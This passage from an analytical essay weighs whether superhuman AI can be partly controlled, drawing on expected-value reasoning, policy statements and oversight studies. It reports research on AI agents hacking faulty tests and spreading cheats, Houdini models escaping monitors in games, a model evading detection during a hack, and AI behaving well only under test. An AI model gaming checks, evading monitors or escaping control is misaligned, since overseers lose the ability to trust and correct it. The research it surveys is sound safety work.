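He then writes the imaginary memoirs of humans who do what ants want. In one, the humans build bridges for their colony and spear anteaters, but they never develop a theory of disease because no ant could ask for one. The colonies die of an infection. In another, the humans are free to act as they like and get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they farm anteaters and release them next to the colonies. Humans who are only allowed to provide information can tell the ants where the food is but can't explain a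 fungus to them. In the last memoir, a council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood physics, and an engineer prepares to send some of the ants off at close to the speed of light.

Conitzer finds none of these completely satisfactory. Promising a better alignment technique doesn't answer him, because he assumes from the start that the technique works. His conclusion applies only to AI of this extreme kind, and he suspects many researchers have a more modest AI in mind, perhaps one vastly superior to people in only some respects. His premise does no harm if it is false, because nobody relies on it to build anything, and if it is true, builders still have a problem that technical success won't solve.

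In *Research Superalignment Should Advance Now with Alternating Competence and Conformity Optimization*, Kim, Yi and colleagues (2025) go further than accepting the premise and believe that people can align a superintelligence. They say this requires that developers can close a moderate gap between what a model knows and how it behaves, without perfect examples to train it on, and a large part of what a sceptic doubts is whether they can.

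Kim and colleagues have a stronger case when they argue, as Bostrom did, that the work has to start before a superintelligence exists. Someone who gives partial control only a one in five chance can agree with that.

### What research adds, and in which worlds

Suppose one in five is the right figure. A common argument for still assuming that partial control is possible is that control research makes no difference in the other four-fifths of cases, so researchers lose nothing by ignoring them. Card players reason the same way when only an ace can save them, so they play as if the next card will be an ace.

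Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that partial control is attainable and that, if it is, a research project raises the chance of success from 0.3 to 0.4. The project's expected gain is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. A weaker project that raises the chance of success only to 0.35 has an expected gain of 0.01. The first project has twice the expected gain of the second whatever the chance that control is attainable, because both gains are multiplied by that chance. Assuming that partial control is attainable therefore doesn't change which of two control projects is better.

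The assumption that a superhuman AI can be partly controlled misleads people when one of their options would also help if control were unattainable. Working towards an agreement not to build a superhuman AI might be such an option. Suppose this work adds 0.03 in every case.

| Work | Gain if control is attainable (chance 0.2) | Gain if it isn't (chance 0.8) | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control research | 0.10 | 0 | 0.020 |
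| An agreement not to build | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.030 |
| Control research that also shows when control is failing | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.036 |

Someone who takes the premise as given compares 0.10 for ordinary control research with 0.03 for the agreement, and chooses control research. Over all cases, the agreement is better, and control research would do at least as well only if the chance that control is attainable were at least 0.3. The third option is better than both because its tests might persuade people to stop in time. Researchers who take the premise as given would see no advantage in those tests, because the tests help only if control is unattainable, which these researchers have assumed is not the case.

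Researchers also often make several such assumptions at once. A researcher might assume that control is attainable, that the AI will resemble current models, that it will give some warning before it becomes dangerous, that companies will adopt the safeguard, and that there will be time to finish it. Each may look reasonable, with a probability of 0.7. If they are independent, the probability that all five hold is 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17, so a project that needs all of them is wasted about five times in six. That probability could be as high as 0.7 if the same facts make all five true, but the researcher would have to show that. Yudkowsky warned in 2022 that people who keep adding convenient assumptions soon end up planning for a world that is very unlikely to be the real one.

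These numbers partly support Yampolskiy's complaint that researchers should show the problem to be solvable before they invest in solving it. Researchers who knew whether control is attainable would work on control if it is and on the agreement if it isn't, for an expected gain of 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.03 = 0.044. Without that knowledge, the better choice is the agreement, which gives 0.03, so knowing first adds 0.014. But if finding out takes half the available time, and so halves what the later work achieves, the expected gain falls to 0.022, which is less than the 0.03 from starting on the agreement at once.

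Trying may also be the only way to find out whether partial control is possible. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky says "impossible" can mean either that a mathematical proof from stated axioms rules something out or that "I can't see any way to do that." People use "solvable" just as loosely, and many problems were first shown to have a solution when someone solved them.

Computer scientists don't always abandon a problem that looks hopeless. Conitzer gives the example of NP-complete problems, a large family for which nobody knows a fast and exact general method. Once researchers learn that a problem is NP-complete, they usually stop looking for such a method but keep developing ways to solve it reasonably well in a reasonable time. Conitzer thinks aligning superintelligence matters too much to give up on, though he considers pessimism about doing it well a natural conclusion.

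### Chalk for a doomed climber

In the table, control research does no harm where control is unattainable. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, argue that it might. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. Giving it to her would be irresponsible, because the chalk can't prevent the fall and would only let her fall from higher up. The three philosophers think the same reasoning applies to AI:

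1. A safety failure will occur. (They count any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. A first failure is likely to do more harm if AI has become stronger by then.
3. Safety measures raise the power you expect AI to have when it first fails.
4. You shouldn't do something if you expect it to make things go worse.

If all four are true, people should not make AI safer. The argument doesn't apply to most ordinary precautions. For example, sterilising a hospital's scalpels does not make next year's scalpels more dangerous. The argument is more likely to apply to partial control, because that control may not last. If a safeguard holds for three years and then fails, it makes the failure more harmful if companies spend those years making their AI stronger.

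Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply, one of which comes from optimists who deny the first premise because they expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people or devices, and that near-perfect safety requires very precise control, while almost any use of great power can do damage. They add that even if AI strengthens attack and defence equally, chance will sooner or later favour the attack for a while, and it could succeed in that time.

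Mitigators deny the second premise and want to limit the damage from a failure. One objection is that damage is easier to cause than to undo. Mitigation could also make the date of the failure less predictable, which raises the expected damage if damage grows at an increasing rate the later the failure happens. Suppose damage equals the square of the year in which the failure happens. A failure in year 5 does 25 units of damage, but if the failure is equally likely to happen in year 1 or year 9, the average damage is 41 units, although the average date is the same.

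Holists look beyond the first failure, because people might learn from it or the benefits of AI might outweigh it. In another case, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. You clearly should, even though saving it makes the first attack much bigger. The philosophers agree, but they doubt that anyone can be as sure that an AI catastrophe will happen whatever people do. They add that an AI that seems safe could attract more funding and bring the catastrophe closer.

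Nobody knows that a failure will occur, as the first premise says, but the argument doesn't need that certainty. Safeguards that will probably fail can still do more harm than good. Suppose an AI without safeguards would fail early and do 10 units of harm. With safeguards, there is a chance q that it never fails, and otherwise it fails later and does 50 units of harm. The safeguards reduce the expected harm only if (1 − q) × 50 is less than 10, so q must be above 0.8. If the later failure is only twice as bad as the early one, q must be above 0.5.

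A better objection is that there are other options besides giving the climber chalk or withholding it. Somebody could persuade her to come down. Cappelen and colleagues accept that fixing handles to the rock might be a great idea, since she could climb by them and also grab one as she falls. They mention bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of their argument. A safeguard is no longer like chalk if it comes with a limit on the AI's power and people keep to that limit. Whether control research does harm depends largely on what companies do once they have it.

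### When building pays

In the example, an AI turns out well only if partial control is attainable and somebody achieves it, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. Let B be the benefit of success and L the loss from failure, both compared with not building. Building pays in expectation only if

0.08B > 0.92L, which means B > 11.5L.

A company that assumes control is attainable would put the chance of success at 0.4, so it would need a benefit only 1.5 times the loss. The assumption makes building the AI look almost eight times easier to justify, even though the company has no new evidence about the AI.

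The same calculation shows when control research does more harm than good by making people more willing to build the AI. Suppose B is five times L. Without the research, the chance of success is 0.06 and building the AI has an expected value of −0.64L. With the research, the expected value is −0.52L, so the research helps if somebody is going to build the AI in any case. But suppose the chance that anybody builds it is 50% without the research. If the research makes people confident enough to raise that chance above about 62%, the expected loss is greater than it would have been without the research.

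People who want to keep building AI have serious reasons, and anyone who wants them to stop has to weigh what would be lost. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), expects AI to bring enormous gains in medicine, science and poverty reduction. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* makes a similar case and adds that AI is already helping to find treatments and defend against cyberattacks. An essay in the magazine Persuasion argues that a ban could deprive people of the tools they need against other threats to their existence, such as a new virus, an asteroid or runaway climate change.

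All of this counts toward B, but only to the extent that people couldn't get it from weaker AI. The argument from other threats has a limit that doesn't depend on how anyone values the future. If a superhuman AI would remove a 5% risk of extinction from other causes, it lowers the total risk only if its own risk of causing extinction is below 5%. In the example, the chance of failure is 92%. The Persuasion essay avoids this problem by rejecting the claim that AI will escape human control, so its disagreement is about the chance of failure.

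Rivals make a bigger difference to the calculation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, and that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Suppose that a rival will certainly build if you don't, and has a 0.05 chance of success against your 0.08. Building first then improves the expected outcome by 0.03B + 0.03L, which is positive however bad failure would be.

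In this case the careful company should build, even though everybody would be better off if nobody did. But each company can make the same calculation about the others. If the race makes them hurry and the chance of success falls to 0.04, the careful company makes things worse by joining. The argument therefore needs evidence about what the rival will do and how the race changes the chance of success.

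Amodei rejects the idea that AI is a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how people build and govern AI. He is right that the probability can change, and in the example research had already raised it from 0.06 to 0.08. But we can know that people can change a probability without knowing how much they have changed it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, with hardly any argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

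### Who has to prove it

When the numbers are this uncertain, the decision often depends on what happens by default if nobody proves anything. In October 2025, a group of scientists, religious leaders and other public figures tried to set that default in advance with their Statement on Superintelligence, which appears in full in Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The Future of Life Institute has counted more than 71,000 signatures.

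Under this rule, the people who want to build superintelligence have to produce the evidence. The second condition addresses the charge that companies are gambling with other people's lives, because those people would have to be asked first. In the organisers' own polling, 64% agreed with the statement and 5% favoured the status quo, according to *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, a post on a discussion forum.

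The first condition is harder to apply because scientists would have to agree about a superintelligence before anyone had built one, using only evidence from weaker systems and from theory. If such evidence could never convince them, the ban would be permanent. Some signatories might welcome that, but the wording allows for the ban to end.

The British government has adopted the principle that humans must control AI, but it has not quite decided who has to prove what. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", in a statement 10 Downing Street published as *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He wants the G20 countries to agree on four guardrails in 2027. The first is that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. The others cover openness about risks,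 independent checks on developers, and public benefit.

The principle is a demand, so it can't be false in the way a prediction can. People can accept it whether they think control is easy, difficult or impossible. If control is impossible, the only way to comply is not to build a superhuman AI. 10 Downing Street does not specify what should happen to a developer that fails the independent checks.

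Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, had just written to Burnham that current safety techniques have significant limitations, with "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. For the signatories of the Statement, this lack of evidence is enough to keep a ban in place.

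Amodei starts from the opposite default. He believes that people can build AI safely and says, in remarks quoted by Common Dreams, that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise does not require stopping for lack of evidence that the techniques will work. Somebody would have to convince him that they won't, which is much harder, as the failure of the impossibility proofs shows.

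His legislative proposals are stricter than his promise. They include independent tests, government power to block unsafe models, and safety thresholds companies must meet before going further. They might also include a 60- to 90-day wait before a powerful new model could help develop its successor. US Representative Greg Casar thinks slowing down is not enough. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw AI too powerful for people to control.

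OpenAI has changed its position on when developers need safeguards. In a 2025 blog post quoted in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), the company wrote that no one should deploy a superintelligent system without being able to align and control it, which left companies free to build one first. By 30 November 2026, it wanted developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The change matters because an AI that could escape its developers' control might do so before they deploy it.

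OpenAI's version is more practical than the Statement's because developers would have to prove something about the next step, not about superintelligence in general. The first threshold would concern whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. To compare models, OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other tests. A common measure could show when a model has reached a threshold, but not whether the safeguards are good enough to pass it. Mint's *People must remain in control of future* quotes the company conceding that interpreting the standards will take some judgement, so it matters a great deal who interprets them.

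OpenAI has said that it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September for safety and security work, and it cites the competitive disadvantage of doing so as a reason for common standards. A company that accepts the burden of proof alone may lose its lead to a rival that doesn't.

### From the calculation sheet to the concrete

The laboratory that plans to have its AI design its successor's training has several decisions to make, and the assumption that partial control is possible helps less with each successive decision.

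1. **Which safeguard to study.** The premise is enough. If all the candidates are worthless without attainable control, the chance that control is attainable drops out of the comparison.
2. **How much to spend on safeguards and how much on other work.** The laboratory needs an honest estimate of that chance, because an agreement with its rivals might be worth having either way. It can't use the premise as the estimate.
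3. **Whether to announce a promising result.** This depends on how its managers, investors and rivals would react. If they would build sooner or build something stronger, the result may be chalk.
4. **Whether to start the training run.** The laboratory needs evidence about its own arrangements, such as whether the ten reviewers catch the changes that colleagues plant for them and whether a pause order really stops the computers. It also needs a defensible estimate of the loss if they fail, most of which would fall on people outside the company.
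5. **Whether to release the successor.** Evidence about the reviewers is no longer sufficient, because the claim of control over the run expired on day 90. The laboratory now needs evidence about the successor itself, including how it behaves when it has a chance to resist.

Researchers can use the assumption to plan control methods before a superhuman AI exists, but they shouldn't commit to those methods until someone has measured how far that AI, or one very much like it, can be controlled.

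## Testing the assumption on systems that exist

The engineer can't weigh a press that the maker is still building, but she can load a trial section of floor with 40 tonnes of sandbags. If the floor cracks, she needs a stronger one. Even if it holds, she has shown only that it can bear 40 tonnes at rest, and the press will also pound it. Researchers who study control have the same problem. They experiment on a stand-in, which is an existing system or task used in place of the superhuman AI. They then have to justify the transfer, which is the step from their result to a claim about the superhuman AI itself.

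### Choosing a stand-in

A test on existing systems is a good stand-in for the superhuman case if it shares what makes that case hard. Scalable oversight is hard because the overseer is less capable than the AI, and researchers can reproduce this today by using a weaker overseer. They ask people who have never studied a field to judge answers in it, or they have an older model judge a newer one.

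Researchers also need to know the right answers to mark the overseer's judgements, so they mostly use questions that an expert or a computer has already settled. A superhuman AI will matter most on questions that nobody has settled, so an overseer's score in an experiment may overstate how well the overseer would do on those questions.

A useful experiment counts separately how many bad plans the overseer catches and how many good ones it blocks, because the overseer's overall accuracy can be misleading. If 99 of an AI's 100 plans are harmless and a reviewer approves all 100, the reviewer is right 99% of the time but misses the only harmful plan.

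*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) distinguishes the ability to oversee AI research from the oversight that actually happens, since a company may skip checks because of cost or negligence. The important measure is the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets. Experiments with paid volunteers measure the ability to oversee, but they can't show whether a laboratory in a hurry would use it.

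### Guards and Houdinis

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows between the overseer and the AI it oversees. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, usually the weaker AI, and a Houdini, which tries to get past it. Many AI models play both roles against each other, and each model gets a separate rating for each role. The difference between the Guard's rating and the Houdini's gives the chance of winning, by the same formula as in chess. A Guard with the same rating as the Houdini wins half the time, and one that is 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time.

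The 400-point gap in the study's main results is instead a gap in general ability, which Engels and colleagues take from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. A model that is 400 points ahead there should win about ten votes in 11. How much this lead helps depends on the game. If each point of general ability adds only half a point to a Houdini's skill in the game, a 400-point lead adds 200 points. A Guard that would win half the time against a Houdini of equal general ability would then still win 24% of the time.

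Engels and colleagues assume that skill at any game stays flat until a player is clever enough to play, then rises steadily, and levels off when there is nothing left to learn. They tested this on a game in which two players take turns counting up by one to four numbers, and whoever says "21" wins. The models' results roughly fitted the pattern. Anyone who leaves the count at 1, 6, 11 and 16 wins, so once a model has found this strategy, more intelligence doesn't help it. A person who goes first and knows the strategy would beat a superintelligence every time. People who design safeguards would like all oversight to work this way, but the four games that Engels and colleagues chose to represent oversight are much less favorable to the Guard.

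| Game | What the Houdini does | What the Guard does | Guard's success at a 400-point general gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Two Houdinis argue for opposite answers to a question | Judges which answer is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Hides among five villagers and eliminates them one by one | The villagers discuss who it is and vote it out | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Hides a fault in a program that still passes its usual tests | Inspects the program for hidden behaviour | 10.0% |
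| Wargames | Plays an AI that tries to escape from a fictional company | Plays the company's monitor | 9.4% |

A judge who tosses a coin in Debate is right half the time, so a success rate of 51.7% means that the judge has learned almost nothing from the debate. A Guard that plays at random in the other three games almost never wins, so Debate's higher rate does not show that it is the best of the four.

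### Climbing in steps

The percentages in the table are for nested oversight. A trusted AI checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted AI and checks the next. Oversight succeeds only if every step does, so Engels and colleagues multiply the steps' chances of success and look for the number of steps that gives the highest overall chance.

An invented example shows why the number matters. Suppose each general point is worth one point in the game to both sides, and Guards have a head start of 600 points over Houdinis of the same general ability. People want to oversee an AI that is 1,000 general points above the one they trust. In one jump, the Guard is 400 points behind and succeeds 9% of the time. With one model halfway between, each Guard is 100 points ahead in its own game and wins 64% of the time, so both steps succeed 41% of the time. Five steps raise this to 62%, but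 twenty reduce it to 44% because each step is another chance to fail.

Whether intermediate steps help depends on the head start. Suppose instead that Houdinis have a head start of 100 points and the general gap is 300. Oversight in one jump again succeeds 9% of the time, but in two steps it succeeds less than 4%. A laboratory that plans to have each AI oversee the next should therefore first find out which side the task favours when both are equally able.

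The four games also differ in how much each side gains from general ability. In Debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters gained nothing. In Backdoor Code, the Houdinis gained more than the Guards did, which is worrying. But stronger Houdinis only produced working faults more often and were no better at deceiving the Guard once they had one, so part of what looks like better deception in this game is ordinary programming skill.

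The Wargames result is the hardest to interpret. A third AI, Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrated each game and decided at the end whether the AI trying to escape had succeeded. In 12% of the games, it invented a scientist called Dr Anya Sharma for that AI to manipulate. The 9.4% figure depends on Gemini's judgments about what is plausible in a story, and the games didn't test any real locks or passwords.

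The table doesn't show that people would keep control of a superhuman AI one time in ten. The Houdinis were following instructions to misbehave, the Guards had nothing like option control, and nobody knows how many points ahead a superhuman AI would be. Votes may also stop measuring ability once people can't tell which answer is better. Still, Engels and colleagues found that success generally fell as the gap widened. Anyone who expects oversight to work at a large gap needs to explain what will make the real task easier for the overseer than these games were.

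They also show how to turn a failure rate into a duration. If an AI gets a chance to escape every τ months and succeeds with probability p each time, the chance that people still have control after t months is

(1 − p)^(t/τ).

If control has one chance to fail each month, and fails with probability p = 10% each time, it has a half-life of 6.6 months. With p = 1%, the half-life is almost six years. A laboratory that specifies reliability and duration separately should check that the two are consistent.

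### What helps a weak judge

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) doubt the one encouraging trend in Debate. Engels and colleagues kept the questions equally difficult throughout, so the better judges may just have known more of the answers. To test whether debate itself helps, researchers have to vary the arrangement as well as the judge, as several studies did in 2026.

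Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used programming problems and logic puzzles that a computer could mark. A strong AI proposed an answer, a second copy of it (the critic) agreed or disagreed, and a weaker AI (the judge) gave the verdict. In three of five pairings of strong and weak models, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points out of 100, mostly because the judge approved fewer wrong answers. In the other two, the critic made no difference, and the judge tended to note objections without checking them. The critic helped only where it was better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge checked its objections. One written criticism worked as well as a full exchange of arguments. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings can't establish a general rule.

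Very weak judges may do better when AI advisers resolve their disagreements than when they debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two advisers work through their disagreement step by step until they agree. The weakest judges did 6.3% better with this method than with debate, while stronger judges did about 3% worse. Only one pair of advisers produced this pattern. The method also has a weakness as a form of control, because two misaligned advisers would agree with each other too.

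In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), debate helped human judges more consistently than AI judges. People chose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar technology, giving 507 judgements across the experiments. Around half of them started with a mistaken belief about the subject. Reading a debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while talking to a single AI that argued for one assigned answer did not help. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

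Groups of people did better still, with a weighted vote raising their accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. This is encouraging for a laboratory with ten reviewers, but its claim of partial control requires the reviewers to catch 99 of every 100 unapproved changes. Letting the judges talk before they vote may not help. Carro and colleagues found that, in panels of similar judges, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it.

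Together these results make Engels and colleagues' single figure for Debate less informative, because the same procedure can help one judge, leave another unaffected and mislead a third. A laboratory therefore has to test its own combination of judge, critic and task. The effects of training also vary. Carro and colleagues mention one study in which training with debate reduced cheating and another in which the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

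### Overseers who want to agree

In most debate experiments, the judge doesn't know which answer the AI prefers. Real overseers usually will, because the AI will have given them its plan. Recchia and colleagues tested what happens when people know the AI's answer and have heard that it is usually but not always correct.

In the first experiment, 192 people answered questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language that almost nobody speaks. The AI was right on three questions out of four. People were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after questioning the AI, so they would have done better to copy its answers. Some of them first read the AI's arguments for both possible answers. This made no overall difference, but it improved their accuracy when the AI was wrong, which are the cases that matter for control.

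People had much better conditions in the second experiment. The 106 paid freelancers each researched 48 questions, spending about 20 minutes on each, and could use the internet but no other AI. Half also got the AI's suggestions about what to look up. They were right 73% of the time, and the other half 74%. Ten people who never saw the AI's answers scored 73%.

Doing research also made people more confident in the AI's answer when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and favour evidence for what you already believe. A wrong answer usually contains several true statements, and someone who confirms these may come to trust the conclusion too. The same thing happened to the later participants, who could earn $15 for each correct answer.

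These methods were simple, and the experts who reviewed the AI's suggestions thought fewer than half would have helped. Other methods might work better. But the experiment copies an important feature of the laboratory's situation. The laboratory's reviewers will look at a plan from an AI that has been right about nearly everything, and they will probably expect it to be right again. They could write down what they would reward and why before they open the plan. Even then, people who know an AI well can often guess what it will recommend.

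### Work that a computer can check

Anyone can check that 83 × 97 = 8,051, even if they don't know how to find the two factors. If an AI's work can be checked this easily, people can reject wrong answers without being as clever as the AI.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the most impressive example so far. The mathematician Levent Alpöge released it in November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. Alpöge had found it with Anthropic's AI, Claude, and said he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Nobody could have read the whole thing by the next day, when the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that it was correct. (Mathlib is a library of mathematics already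 written in Lean.)

The communities used several independent checking programs, two of which have been proven unable to accept an incorrect proof. They also ran the checks on an inert copy, so that any malicious code in the original files could not interfere. This precaution guards against the AI itself disrupting the checks. If Claude had tried to hide a false step, the trick would have had to work on every checker.

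The computer check would also have accepted a valid proof of a slightly different statement. Volunteers therefore used two separate tools to confirm that Alpöge's statement matched the definition of the Riemann hypothesis already in Mathlib, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). People had written that definition before the proof existed, and they could read it.

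In the form with five blanks, mathematicians controlled whether a wrong proof would be accepted as right, despite honest mistakes and deliberate tricks, with close to 100% reliability, for as long as anyone keeps the file. They did not control which method Claude used or whether people would understand it. This is partial control over an AI that is superhuman in one field, and it would work just as well if the AI were a thousand times better at mathematics.

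The laboratory's training plan cannot be checked the way a proof can, because nobody knows how to write "the successor will have the aims we want" as a statement that a computer could prove from the code. A wrong proof also does no harm before it is checked, but the surest way to find out what a training plan produces is to carry it out, which could itself do harm.

The reviewers can still check some parts of the plan. For example, a computer can confirm that the code on the machines is the code they approved. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes a general rule for such cases, that reviewers should accept an AI's answer only because it has passed checks that each have a known maximum chance of letting a false claim through. If that maximum is one in two and the checks are independent, a false claim passes ten of them less than once in a thousand times. Reviewers following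 this rule would ignore the AI's explanations, however persuasive. But nobody has such a check for the claim that a successor will accept correction.

### When the check itself is wrong

Faulty automatic checks can also teach AI to misbehave. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so that correct code failed it. An agent could act honestly by submitting the correct code anyway or reporting the test, or it could cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test required, which the instructions forbade. Vaid ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents from six leading models.

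Agents that worked alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of what each had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Agents cheated 94% of the time when they could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, and 4% of the time when the record contained only honest work.

Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read all the code and approved only one of 172 cheats. But of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record, almost always labeled "rejected", 59 went on to cheat. The reviewer controlled which code the system accepted much better than it controlled what the agents tried to do. The agents may have learned how to cheat from the record as well as taken it as permission, because it contained a working way to pass a test that honest code couldn't pass.

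Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each could see the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Three rounds after agents first saw its code, 30% of them were cheating. Those with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time and the others 2%. Warnings from honest agents kept the overall figure at 12%. In smaller teams, one warning cut the number of cheats from 61 in 80 to 12, and a second cut it to 2. But once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

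Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. Cheating therefore doesn't inevitably spread among AI agents. Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and only programming tasks, and planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. In the networks, the cheating didn't carry over to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

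The model seemed fairly honest when tested alone but cheated almost every time in a group, although its weights and the rule against cheating were the same in both settings. A laboratory that tests its AI one copy at a time could therefore underestimate how often the copies will cheat when they work together. If many copies of the AI work on the successor's training, the reviewers should test them together and keep rejected changes out of any log that the other copies can read.

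None of these agents was trying to escape. The OpenAI model's hack of Hugging Face was a more serious failure. CBS News reported that the model behaved in ways that seemed designed to avoid detection.

### Contained or aligned

Suppose the laboratory prevents anything like that by keeping its AI on isolated computers that it can't escape. The laboratory can safely ask it for a proof, because a computer will find any mistake. But if the laboratory asks for a training plan, a misaligned AI could still write one that passes its own aims to its successor, and the reviewers might not notice.

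Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind plan for each generation of AI to help align the next. They point out that this help is worth having only if the model giving it is aligned. A model that people have merely contained can't be relied on for this job, however strong the containment is.

Containment is still useful because the laboratory can study a contained AI, catch it misbehaving, and use it for work that can be checked. That might include some alignment research, if the laboratory can check the results well enough. But nested oversight requires more, because the AI that was a Houdini in one round has to be a trustworthy Guard in the next. Losing to a good Guard does not make an AI trustworthy. The laboratory also needs evidence about the AI's motives, and tests of motives are the ones that transfer least easily.

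### Before and after

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that the most important test can't take place. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book on superintelligence, they divide AI development into two periods, called Before and After. In the first, an AI is too weak to kill its developers or resist their corrections, so they can test it and survive the failures. In the second, it could succeed if it tried. Developers therefore have to do all their testing Before, on methods that must work After.

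Yudkowsky and Soares compare testing existing AI systems to making a colleague called Bob the pretend dictator of a town, to see whether he would abuse his power as dictator of your country. The townspeople can still beat him up and take the job away, so his good behaviour there tells you little about what he would do with an army.

Carlsmith's inequality shows how little good behavior in tests reveals about an AI that could take over. The employee who considered stealing from her company stayed honest when her chance of success was below 37% if her distaste for stealing was 5, and below 60% if it was 40. With a distaste of 120, which is more than she could gain, she would never steal. If the company only tests her with chances below 37%, all three versions of her will have clean records. An AI that can take over has a chance of success close to 100%, and at those odds only the third version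 would stay honest.

A natural reply is that developers could convince an AI that it is able to take over, when it is not, and see what it does. Yudkowsky and Soares object that this tests an AI that is foolish enough to believe them. A superintelligence that has built its own means of escape, and understands it in detail, is in a different state of mind from a weaker AI that has read about one in a message. They allow that a good enough theory of how AI thinks could let developers predict the superintelligence's behavior from the weaker AI's, but the theory would face its first real test only once an AI was able to take over.

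They also warn against trusting a good record. Newton's theory of gravity made excellent predictions for centuries, but it would have failed anyone who used it to send a parcel to another star at close to the speed of light. The only hints of this flaw were small anomalies, such as a slight drift in Mercury's orbit.

### Whether there has to be a first critical try

Carlsmith accepts much of this but disputes how inevitable the problem is. In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, he ties it to the moment when AI first gains a decisive strategic advantage, roughly the ability to disempower all humans if it tries. A single AI might have that advantage, as might a group of AIs that can coordinate, or a number of AIs that would succeed if they all happened to seek power over a short or longer period.

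Carlsmith thinks people should try to keep the rest of the world strong enough to stop any single AI, so that they never have to depend entirely on one AI's motives. Stopping a group of AIs that work together is harder, because the rest of the world would probably need other powerful AIs to stay strong, and those might join the group. If the AIs' attempts were spread over a longer period, people would have more time to notice one and recover before the next.

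Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system of AIs policing each other is also a scheme that has to work the first time. Vaid's experiments offer some support, since one visible cheat was enough to set off many others even though the agents had no common plan. Carlsmith describes a similar danger, in which one AI's open attempt to seize power makes trying more attractive to others. But copying a cheat in a programming exercise is very different from joining a rebellion, and the refusal of Claude Opus 5.5 suggests that a mixture of models might be safer than copies of one.

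Carlsmith's other reply is that a first try can go well. Engineers landed people on the moon at the first attempt because they had learned enough from less dangerous work. You can also be confident that your best friend wouldn't kill you, even though he has never had a chance to do it safely. People can also learn from an AI that tries to take over and fails.

In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith calls the remaining difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers have to get safe behaviour in dangerous situations by training and testing in safe ones. They need it only in the dangerous situations the AI will actually meet, not in every imaginable one. They also have a great advantage over psychologists because they can run an AI through vast numbers of situations at computer speed, change one detail, and run it again.

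He lists five things that make this harder than judging a friend. Even in a safe test, developers may be unable to tell whether the AI behaved well, or may recognise good behaviour but be unable to produce it. They cannot set up some safe situations, such as a world in which somebody has already cured cancer. The AI may be working against the tests, and nobody can yet read its thoughts reliably. As AI gets more capable, the safe tests run out. Even a conversation could be dangerous if the AI is persuasive enough.

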